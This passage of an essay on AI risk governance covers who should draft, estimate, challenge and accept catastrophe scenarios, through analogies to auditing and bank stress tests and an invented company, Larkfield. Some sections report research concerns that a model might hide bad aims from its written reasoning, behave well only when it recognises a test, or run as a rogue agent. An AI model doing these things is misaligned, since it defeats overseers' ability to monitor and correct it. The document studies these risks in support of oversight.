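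| Setting the scenario or outcome | Almost none | Staff spend weeks on a disaster that the company would not have chosen to study |

In the power grid case, outside testers could measure how often the model breaks into a mock control network. They could do this on the company's servers, without a copy of the weights. But they wouldn't learn from these tests that the scenario had left out a dishonest employee. A reviewer who read the drafts and interviewed staff might notice the omission. Someone who has investigated real attacks on power companies might think of an attack route that nobody at the company had considered.

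A company that buys only tests gets independent answers to questions it chose itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to independent scenario writing. METR made its own assessment of the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission, rather than commenting on a company's analysis. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, so METR could examine the same danger at four companies over the same month. The report states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

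### Who picks and pays the reviewer

The best evidence that it matters how reviewers are chosen and paid comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many of them to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 factories.

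The economists randomly selected about half the factories for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. Factories in the first group no longer picked their auditor. The experiment assigned them one at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

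Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. In repeat measurements, 59 percent did. Auditors on the new terms were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Emissions from the factories they audited also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

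Because the economists assigned factories at random, the new terms very probably caused these changes. But they introduced the terms as a package, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of random selection from that of the fixed fee or the repeat measurements. A second technician can also check a pollution reading, whereas nobody can measure the true chance of a two-week blackout. An AI company could therefore use repeat measurements only for work that someone can repeat, for instance by having a second organisation rerun a few of the reviewer's tests.

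A company can make a scenario's risk look lower by choosing who reviews the analysis, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose four competent reviewers would put the probability of the grid scenario at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 percent, and the company's limit is 0.3 percent. A company that knows their views can pick the first, whose review will support a release. If it chose at random, the estimate would be above the limit three times out of four.

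The company should pay a fixed fee into a fund before it knows who the reviewer will be, and someone without a stake in the release should draw the reviewer's name from a list of qualified candidates. The contract should cover several reviews, so that a reviewer doesn't lose the second by being harsh in the first.

This is harder for AI than for pollution, because few organisations can do the work. METR, for example, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and is one of the four organisations that OpenAI invited to assess its models from the inside. Even a reviewer that takes no money may worry about losing access to the unreleased models it studies. A law or a long contract that guaranteed access might solve that problem, but a fund wouldn't.

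### Comply or explain

Many banks seem to have adjusted their stress test models in their own favour. Kok and colleagues describe how the European Central Bank checks the banks' figures in three rounds over several months. It compares each bank's projections with those of similar banks and with results from its own "challenger" models, which apply the same method to every bank.

If a bank's figure differs materially from the ECB's, the ECB flags it and asks the bank to comply or explain, which means adopting the ECB's view or presenting evidence for its own. If the gap remains in the last round and the explanation is still too weak, the bank has to comply.

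Kok and colleagues studied whether this scrutiny affected how much risk banks took afterwards. They compared 63 banks that went through the 2016 stress test with 69 smaller ones that didn't, using data from 2015 and 2017. They measured risk by risk-weight density, a bank's risk-weighted assets divided by its total exposures. Bank rules give riskier loans a higher weight. If a bank has lent €100 billion and the weighted total is €40 billion, its density is 40 percent.

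After the test, density at the tested banks fell by about 4.2 percentage points relative to untested banks. If density at untested banks had stayed the same, the bank in the example would have gone from 40 to 35.8 percent. The fall was greater where scrutiny was more intense. Tested banks with an above-median number of flags reduced their density by 5.6 points more than other tested banks, and a third round of questions was associated with a further fall of 2.5 points. The amount of capital at stake in the flags made no detectable difference.

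A bank can lower its density by lending to safer borrowers or by using a model that assigns lower weights to the same loans, and the second doesn't reduce risk. Kok and colleagues therefore looked separately at loans whose weights come from the regulators' standard method. The result held, so banks' use of their own models can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The ECB tested banks mainly because they were large, so something else that affected large banks after 2015 could account for part of the fall. Kok and colleagues controlled for size, and the result survived when they compared more similar banks, but this is still weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would give. The study also measures how cautiously banks lent after the test, whereas an AI company would mainly want a reviewer to make its projections more accurate.

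The procedure would still be useful for scenario analysis. A reviewer could estimate each of the five steps in the grid scenario before seeing the company's figures. If the reviewer put the chance of a successful theft at 0.50 and the company put it at 0.32, the company would either adopt the higher figure or send the reviewer its evidence. After three rounds, executives and directors would receive both numbers and the reviewer's exchange with the company.

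The reviewer couldn't make the company comply. The reviewer would also have no record of thousands of past thefts from which to build a challenger model, so the rival estimate would be another expert guess. But it would come from someone with no release date to meet, and executives would know which steps the company had failed to defend. If each round lasts two weeks, the reviewer has to start at least six weeks before the decision.

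### When the supervisor fixes the outcome

Banks had far more freedom in the ECB's 2026 reverse stress test, because ECB Banking Supervision set the capital loss at three percentage points and let them choose the crisis that would cause it. It based that figure on losses over the past two decades. In years when an EU country's banking sector lost capital, the median loss was around 2.25 to 2.5 points, so three points was severe but not outlandish.

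The banks described very different crises. The most common triggers included wars, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks, and about a quarter described a Middle East conflict that included closure of the Strait of Hormuz. When asked what else could go wrong in their scenario, 86 of the 110 banks listed cyberattacks on their operations, and several of the others had already assumed a cyberattack on outside infrastructure. If the ECB had written one scenario for all 110 banks, it would have learned how they cope with that scenario but not what each of them fears most.

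The ECB (2026) published the results on July 31 and found that banks could design crises suited to their own risks, although many failed to account for how a loss of capital can make it harder to raise cash. Supervisors will now take up the weaknesses with each bank. Poor work can count against a bank's governance assessment and so affect its capital requirement. The ECB also let the exercise replace another that banks were due to do that year, which kept the extra cost down. It is too early to know whether any bank became safer as a result.

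An outside body could give AI companies the same kind of assignment, for example by asking every frontier company how its model could contribute to a two-week blackout. If three companies described theft by an employee and the fourth didn't, the fourth would have to explain why. The companies wouldn't have to reveal anything to receive the question, but their answers would be sensitive because a good one is close to an attack plan. The outside body would therefore need to read them on the companies' premises or in a secure facility.

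The ECB could draw on decades of bank losses to choose a severe but believable figure. AI has no such record, and outsiders may pick disasters they already know from films or their own careers. The company's board and risk function should therefore be free to add outcomes but not to replace the one the outsiders set.

A regulator has the clearest authority to set such a test. Until a regulator sets one, several companies' boards could jointly appoint a small panel to choose one outcome a year.

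### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR's three published reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments are the best public evidence of what outsiders can contribute. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act against their users' wishes in ways that lead to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the same danger from Opus 4.6. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

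METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times, and each time it disputed part of the reasoning.

| Published | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main objection | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | The models might pursue bad aims without revealing them in their written reasoning | METR's list of issues shrank from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 and 3 |
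| March 2026 | The risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | The model might recognise tests and behave well because of it, and the evidence on its abilities was thin | METR dropped 6 minor issues and 2 significant ones |
| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe through automated research is very low | A small staff survey couldn't establish this | METR dropped 1 minor issue and 1 significant one, in expectation of corrections |

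The staff survey shows how an estimate can understate a risk without anyone lying. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and the result would have looked reassuring.

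Five employees gave higher answers at first. Three thought the model could probably do the job, and two thought it already could. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that nobody had followed up with the employees who gave lower answers. METR also learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing response as a "no".

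METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it received only summaries of the conversations. METR suggested a larger survey, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1 percent". In the original survey, Anthropic had told staff that the purpose was to help rule the threshold in or out, and had asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see."

The 2025 review led to a more important correction. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic partly relies on reading it to catch bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious-looking reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out but still act on it. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it hadn't trained the model this way. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for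 details, the company looked again, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report.

An internal reviewer could have asked the same question, but somebody checked because METR asked for a written answer and then for the evidence behind it. Risk staff can ask research teams for the same two things.

METR also became less sure of some evidence as it learned more. In early 2026 Anthropic told METR privately that one test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

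### What the reviews couldn't do

The counts in the table come from METR, which graded its own objections. They mostly record changes to a document. Anthropic did suggest steps to reduce the pressure on future models' reasoning. But the models under review were already in use, and none of the three reviews reports that Anthropic delayed or cancelled a release because of METR's findings.

METR also needed that public use to reach its conclusions. In the summary of its May review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research since its release. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but this kind of evidence isn't available when a company is deciding whether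 to release a new model.

The fastest of the three reviews took about four weeks, from February 11, when Anthropic shared its report, to March 12, when METR (2026) published its review. The other two took nine or ten weeks. A company that wants such a review to influence a release has to finish its draft at least a month before the decision.

METR's access was good but incomplete. In 2025 it received the unredacted report, an internal critique and answers to its follow-up questions. It could also interview employees who hadn't seen the company's official answers, which is a sensible way to catch misleading answers, but it had interviewed only one employee by publication. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its training had grown between models. In 2026 it acknowledged that it lacked the expertise in cybersecurity and weapons to judge whether those dangers would appear later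 than automated AI research. A review of the grid scenario would therefore need at least one other organisation.

Anthropic could also veto publication of both 2026 reviews, but it didn't. It removed nothing from the May review, and in March METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about the model's training. An unused veto can still affect a review if the reviewers tone down a sentence to avoid a dispute. Anthropic reduced that danger by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only confidential information.

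Outsiders can also work without the company's help. MCNAIR used public evidence to review Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. It noted how much the finding depended on labour-intensive human evaluations, and asked for third parties to see data that Anthropic hadn't published. Reviewers in this position have no obligations to the company and can publish whatever they like. But they couldn't have discovered the missing survey answer, which METR learned about from private correspondence.

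### Terms of access and independence

The EU Code has rules for outside evaluators but not for outside reviewers of scenarios. It defines independent evaluators as people who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free from its control when they reach their conclusions. The company must give them adequate access, information, time and resources, which can include a version of the model with few safeguards. A fee isn't necessarily financial dependence, so a company can presumably choose and pay its evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat did.

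The Code also lets a company proceed without outside evaluators if it looks early and can't find qualified ones, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is fair while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could discourage applicants by offering them little time or a restrictive contract.

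Anthropic's July 2026 policy has stricter terms for reviewers of its Risk Reports, although it requires a review only in limited circumstances. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. They see everything the law allows. They must keep confidential information secret, but can otherwise publish what they want, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

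These are good terms, and the last would rule out a general veto. The timing is worse, because Anthropic sends the report to reviewers after the executives have decided, within a week of giving it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and trust consider the report.

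In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report, and thought it should at least do so next time. The trust may have been satisfied with what it knew, but regular reviews would be easier to request than a one-off review, which could look like distrust.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to standardise this work. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a company's safety and security claims, based on deep access to private information, and sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest involves a time-limited audit of particular systems, while the highest involves continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. These levels would help readers tell a brief look at one model from a year of access to the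 company's records. But continuous access gives thieves more accounts to attack, so a company shouldn't move up the levels faster than it can secure the auditors' connections.

An audit at any level would mostly verify the company's claims. If the company never claimed to have studied theft by an employee, the auditors might have nothing to verify about that risk. The company should also ask outsiders to write at least one scenario, starting from the harm and without first reading the company's list of scenarios.

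Outsiders shouldn't accept the risk on the company's behalf. They don't answer for its results or control its safeguards, and executives could use their approval to deflect blame after a disaster. Because so few organisations are qualified, a company may have to decide early which ones to keep out of scenario writing so that they can audit the scenarios later.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

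Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside AI companies, and government power to block dangerous training. OpenAI's plan for embedded assessments, announced the same month, is a voluntary step in that direction.

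A resident evaluator could learn things that a visitor would miss, such as an experiment that researchers mention over lunch but that isn't in the evidence file. A resident could also object while the company still had time to run another test. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements 19 days after it began reviewing the research section. Someone already familiar with the survey could have questioned its wording before the 16 employees filled it in.

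The drawback is that residents may start to think like the people around them, or hope for a job there.

Critics have focused on who would benefit from the wider plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was responding to the September essay, before the detailed proposal for resident evaluators, but the same question applies to them. If Anthropic selected and paid its own residents, it would have a great deal of influence over the people meant to oversee it.

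David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Large companies could absorb the cost of hosting evaluators more easily than small ones, but a law could address that by covering only companies with the most capable models. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at who would control the evaluators, but it doesn't make the idea wrong. The proposal would also expose Anthropic to scrutiny it could otherwise avoid.

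A law could have a public body choose the residents and pay them from a levy on the companies. Until such a law exists, a company can write some protections into its contracts. Each resident should leave after about a year and be barred from working at the company for some time afterwards. Residents should be able to enter scenario meetings, read abandoned drafts and speak privately to the board risk committee. They also need the right to disclose that the company refused them evidence, even if they can't describe it.

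Residents should be able to ask the chief risk officer to use the ten-day delay, and should get a written reply if the officer refuses. Residents, like internal auditors, shouldn't approve releases.

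## A worked division of the work for one model release

Larkfield is an invented frontier AI company with about 2,000 employees that wants to release a new model in spring 2027. The names, dates and estimates in this example are illustrative. The company has a chief risk officer with 20 staff who work on catastrophic scenarios, an internal audit team of three, and a board risk committee that regularly meets the chief risk officer alone.

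In autumn 2026, before anyone had tested the new model, the board named a two-week blackout as an outcome the company must study. It also set a limit of 0.3 percent on the chance that the model contributes to one in the year after release. The limit covers all routes to a blackout combined, but this example considers only theft of the model's weights to keep the arithmetic short.

### Who does what

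| Job | Research and product teams | Risk function | Internal audit | Board | External reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Report new dangers and can request scenarios | Writes the detailed brief | None | Leads: names outcomes, sets the limit and deadline | Set one outcome a year |
| Drafting | Write the steps that depend on the model | Leads: one group controls the text | None | None | Write one scenario a year without seeing the company's list |
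| Supplying technical evidence | Lead: run the tests and sign that the file is complete | Reruns a random quarter of the tests | None | Can order a test | Run some tests of their own |
| Estimating | Give their own estimate | Leads: sets the official estimate | None | None | Give a separate estimate |
| Challenging | Reply in writing | Leads: a second group that stayed out of the drafting | None | Questions both sides | Send objections straight to the board |
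| Accepting or refusing the risk | Head of research must sign to accept, and can refuse alone | Signs that the analysis is complete, and can hold a release for ten working days | None | Leads: decides whenever any estimate is above the limit | None |
| Checking the process | Hand over records | Hands over records | Leads | Receives the report | Hand over records |

If every estimate is within the limit, the chief executive and the head of research can accept the risk together. Internal audit has only one job, and the outside organisation that writes a scenario each year can't also review the company's analysis, so that nobody checks their own work. Several groups make and challenge estimates, but each job has one lead, who answers for any gaps.

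### The twelve weeks

| Dates in 2027 | Stage | What happens to the stolen-weights scenario |
|---|---|---|
| January 4–8 | Commission | The risk function writes a brief that fixes the attackers, the tests and the method of estimating. The board risk committee approves it |
| January 11–February 12 | Draft and test | The drafting group updates last year's scenario while the research team runs the tests |
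| February 15–19 | Blind second estimate | The research team and the risk function estimate each step without seeing each other's figures |
| February 22–March 5 | Challenge | The second risk group and anyone else who disagrees object in writing, and the drafters reply |
| February 15–March 12 | External review | The reviewer makes an estimate, then reads the company's figures and objections |
| March 15–19 | Decision | Executives and directors receive the file on Monday, and the board meets on Thursday |
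| March 22–26 | Audit sample | Auditors check the records of four scenarios, including this one |

Larkfield allows 25 weekdays for testing. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and testing methods. That period includes designing, debugging and analyzing the tests as well as running them, so a team that spends two weeks building a test has used half of that minimum. Larkfield's five extra days allow for public holidays and for rerunning tests after someone finds a bug.

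The company drew the external reviewer at random from a list in January. The reviewer has four weeks, about as long as METR's fastest review of an Anthropic report, which is enough for one exchange of questions and evidence but not for three two-week rounds. The audit comes after the decision but before the release, so the file can still go back to the board if the audit finds a serious gap in the records. Larkfield doesn't announce a launch date until the board has met.

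### Fixing the assumptions in January

The brief tells the drafters to include a foreign intelligence service and a dishonest employee among the possible thieves. It requires 100 hacking tests, allows 72 hours for each, and explains how to score an attempt that runs out of time. It also sets out in advance how some results will limit the estimates. For example, if the model breaks into a mock control network in more than 30 of the attempts, nobody may put the chance of a real break-in below 0.50.

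Heart trials provide some evidence for deciding such things early. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had publicly registered the main outcome before publication in all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones. Some other heart-related measure improved significantly in 12 of the later trials, so researchers who were free to pick the main outcome afterwards might have reported success about half the time.

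Registration may not explain the whole drop. Regulators also approved fewer new heart drugs from about 1998, which suggests researchers had fewer good treatments to test. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparisons as the cause, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* compared studies that registered their plans with similar ones that didn't, and found no difference in the proportion of positive results.

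A stricter system, the registered report, seems to work better. Reviewers judge the method before anyone knows the results. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, registered reports tend to contain fewer positive findings than ordinary papers, and 353 researchers who compared the two rated the registered reports' methods as more rigorous. Larkfield therefore has its second risk group criticise the brief before the committee approves it.

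The brief's fixed assumptions can still be wrong. If it had left out the dishonest employee, everyone could have followed it faithfully and missed the danger. Anyone at Larkfield can therefore propose a harsher assumption at any time, but only the committee can approve a milder one.

### A log that somebody checks

After January 8, every change to the brief, the scenario or an estimate goes into a log, with the name of the person who asked for it, the reason and the effect on the result. On February 3, for instance, the research lead asks to cut the time limit for hacking tests from 72 hours to 24 because other projects need the computers. The request is logged with a note that a shorter limit can only make the model look less capable. The committee refuses the request and asks the chief executive to find more computing time.

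A rule that people must declare changes does little if nobody compares the log with the final document. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals. All five journals endorsed a guideline that requires researchers to report the outcomes they planned to measure and explain any changes. In 58 of the trials, the researchers didn't follow it. They added hundreds of outcomes and declared only 13.7 percent of them as additions. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

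Each trial took one to seven hours to check. If scenarios take about as long, three auditors can easily check four of them in a week. The change logs that the EU Code requires don't have to cover earlier drafts of a scenario.

The auditors find one change in their sample that has no log entry. On March 2, a probability in another scenario fell from 0.30 to 0.25. The drafter shows them that 0.30 was a typing error, but they still report the missing entry.

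### Two estimates, made apart

On February 19 the research team and the risk function each hand their estimates to the company secretary, who opens them together. The research team estimates a 0.2 percent chance of a blackout, and the risk function estimates 0.6 percent.

The best evidence for keeping the two apart comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's X-rays. At some centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied the records of 1.1 million women. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader wanted more tests, the second agreed 74.7 percent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 percent if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no problem, seeing the decision made almost no difference to the second reader.

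So second readers seem to have followed a colleague's alarm but not a colleague's reassurance, but an AI company has more reason to worry about reassurance. The centres also weren't randomly assigned to either practice, so other differences between them may have contributed. The study only modestly supports blind estimates, but keeping two spreadsheets separate for a week takes very little effort.

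Separate numbers also help people find out why they disagree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks cyberattacks into steps and gives an estimate for each, partly so that experts can pinpoint where they differ. At Larkfield, the two sides agree on three of the scenario's five steps but disagree on how likely the thieves are to copy the weights (0.20 against 0.40) and to train out the model's caution (0.20 against 0.30).

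The challengers change one figure at a time to see how much each disagreement matters. If the research team adopted the risk function's figure for training out the model's caution, the team's total would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, which is still within the limit. If it adopted the risk function's figure for theft instead, the total would rise to 0.4 percent, so the disagreement about theft matters more.

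The risk function and the research team both put the chance of a successful theft by outsiders at 0.20. The risk function also gives a dishonest employee a 0.25 chance of success, so it puts the chance that at least one of the two routes works at 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.40. The research team considers the employee's route closed because, since December, two people have had to approve any copying of the weights.

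Nobody had tested that rule, so the security team has a trusted employee try three times to copy a harmless file protected in the same way. The rule stops all three attempts. The research team takes this as confirmation and keeps its estimate. The risk function also keeps its estimate, pointing out that three failures in a row would still happen 42 percent of the time if each attempt had a one in four chance of success.

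The other disagreement comes from an omission in the brief, which gave no figure for how much computing time the thieves could afford to retrain the model. The research team assumed a week, while the risk function assumed a month. The log records the omission, and the next brief will include a figure.

### Finding someone who disagrees

Companies often deal with too much agreement by asking someone to play devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports an experiment comparing groups that had a devil's advocate with groups in which one member really held the minority view. The groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending,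 and that a sincere challenge can free others to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong.

Nemeth and colleagues tried three versions of the devil's advocate. In one, the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, but a real dissenter still did better. This suggests a company could weaken a sincere objection by giving the person who holds it an official role.

Assigned critics can still be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using another formal method of debate, but took longer to finish their plans. The study compared two kinds of arranged disagreement, so it doesn't contradict the finding about real dissenters. It suggests that an assigned critic is worth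 having when nobody objects.

Larkfield looks for real disagreement in the blind estimates. It asks everyone who contributed a figure to keep their original numbers, and the second risk group contacts those whose figures are furthest from the official estimate in either direction. One is an engineer who helped install the two-person rule and puts the chance of theft at 0.50. The engineer thinks tired staff on the night shift will approve each other's requests out of habit, and explains this in a signed page that the board receives unedited.

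Signing an objection makes it easier for directors to ask questions, but it also exposes the engineer to retaliation. Larkfield therefore lets people object anonymously through internal audit. If someone does sign, the board risk committee reviews any dismissal or bad performance rating they receive over the next two years.

### Why the board sees both figures

The board receives a file containing the 0.2 and 0.6 percent estimates, the engineer's page and the external reviewer's figure of 0.45 percent. The reviewer thinks a grid operator would restore power sooner than the risk function expects, but agrees with the function about theft.

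There is a reasonable case for combining estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that weather forecasters get more reliable predictions by averaging several models and giving more weight to those that have performed well. Larkfield has no comparable record, because nobody has seen how its estimates of catastrophes turned out. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* says scientists disagree about when to combine experts' judgments, and warns that the share of experts who support an estimate isn't the probability that it is right.

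An average would also be easy to manipulate. The average of 0.2 and 0.6 percent is 0.4 percent, which is over the limit. If the research team had known that Larkfield would average the two figures, it could have lowered the result to 0.3 percent by submitting an estimate of zero. Analysts often average two small probabilities by multiplying them and taking the square root. With that method, the team could have got the same result by submitting 0.15 percent.

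Directors can also use the two estimates to check whether both teams favour the same safeguard. Jackson and colleagues note that the same safeguard may help most in models with very different results. Both of Larkfield's teams favour a cap on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. They expect it to prevent three out of five thefts that would otherwise succeed, whether by outsiders or employees. That would lower the research team's estimate to 0.08 percent, the risk function's to 0.24 percent and the reviewer's to 0.18 percent.

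The board refuses a March release. It orders the company to install the cap at once, because thieves can steal an unreleased model too. It will allow the release once the risk function confirms that the cap works, which happens in mid-April. The directors also have to explain why 0.24 percent is far enough below 0.3 percent, since the EU Code requires a safety margin for uncertainties such as tests that underestimate a model's abilities.

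### Reviewing only what has changed

Larkfield keeps a library of 40 scenarios because it couldn't write them all from scratch in twelve weeks. It reviews ten each quarter regardless of the release schedule, and reviews a scenario sooner if important new evidence appears. Most of the writing therefore happens when nobody is waiting to launch a model.

Each scenario comes with a list of assumptions and the evidence for them, as participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested. In January the drafting group checks which assumptions the new model changes. It finds that 31 scenarios still hold, seven need new estimates and two need rewriting. The EU Code permits this, since signatories don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

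The danger is that small changes accumulate. If each new model is 10 percent riskier than the last, reviewers won't find much difference in any single review, but the risk will more than double after eight releases. The drafting group therefore also compares each new model with the last one that had a complete analysis. A library can also limit people's imagination, so once a year the group writes down every route to a catastrophe it can think of before looking at the 40 already in the library.

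### What it costs

The 20 risk staff and three auditors spend 1,380 working days on the release over twelve weeks. If another 40 engineers each work on it for two weeks, the total is 1,780 days, or about 1.5 percent of the company's working time. Outside reviewers and computing power for tests cost extra.

The work would take far more time and money if every scenario got a full analysis. Murray and colleagues needed nine cybersecurity experts and two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for a single scenario. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, which covers food safety in the EU, says that formal methods of collecting expert judgments take significant time and money, and describes lighter methods for other cases. Larkfield first makes a quick estimate for each scenario, then fully analyzes those with estimates above a tenth of the limit. It also fully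 analyzes two others chosen at random, in case someone has kept a quick estimate low to avoid scrutiny.

Delay is probably the greater drawback. A competitor that tests for five weeks and decides in the sixth could release its model six weeks sooner. If major models come out about every 110 days, six weeks is more than a third of the time between them. Larkfield can recover some of that time by starting the twelve weeks while engineers are still refining the model, but it then has to repeat any test that later changes might affect.

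Product managers may also try to avoid the process by calling a new model a minor update, so the rules should depend on what the model can do. At Larkfield, any version that scores noticeably higher on a short set of hacking, biology and autonomy tests needs a review.

### A version for a company of 100

A company with 100 employees can't afford two groups of risk staff or an audit department. It might have one executive responsible for risk and two analysts, who would mostly challenge scenarios written by the research team.

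Most of the cheaper safeguards would still work. Someone can write down the assumptions before testing starts, and two people can make separate estimates in an afternoon. An ordinary shared document can serve as the log if it saves every version. An outside firm could spend two days after each release comparing the log with the final file. A director who doesn't work for the company should receive both estimates, as Larkfield's board does.

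The company would save more time by studying fewer scenarios, perhaps eight instead of 40, than by rushing each one. Testing a dangerous ability properly takes about as long in a small company as in a large one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that groups could share components of their analyses, such as standard descriptions of the steps in a cyberattack. Small companies could share these without revealing their weaknesses.

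The EU Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. But the EU defines such companies by their finances as well as their headcount, so a developer with 100 staff and a large income may not qualify.

The external reviewer matters more here because the analysts probably know everyone on the research team. If the company can pay for only one outside review a year, it should use it on the scenario where the two estimates differ most.

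### When both lines use the same AI model

A small company may be tempted to use AI to fill its missing posts, and staff at a large one will probably use AI for drafting and estimating. If the research team and the risk function rely on the same model, both drafts may leave out the possibility of a dishonest employee because it was missing from the model's output. The two teams will then mistake their agreement for confirmation.

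Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 questions that had already been settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

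Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. Under a standard formula, averaging two equally accurate estimators whose errors have a correlation of r is as good as averaging 2 / (1 + r) independent ones. Two people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 1.7 independent estimators, while two AI models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.1, so the second model adds very little.

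Spiro tested older models, but better ones may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

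AI estimates may also be too low. Murray and colleagues compared human experts with AI models told to act as experts. The models gave a lower estimate of total risk, and the gap widened when the AI systems under consideration could do harder tasks. The models also gave their answers with more certainty. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but a company shouldn't use the lower figure just because it was cheaper to get. Jackson and colleagues add that a model used to estimate AI risk is built much like the models it assesses, and that models' answers may become biased or even strategic as they become more capable.

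*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises research finding that people who brainstorm with AI also tend to produce less varied ideas than people who don't. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) recommends leaving the first ideas to people and using AI to refine them. Larkfield follows that order, so staff write the list of attackers and their first estimates without AI. After the company secretary opens the estimates, both teams can use any approved model to look for mistakes and missing steps, and the log records which one they used.

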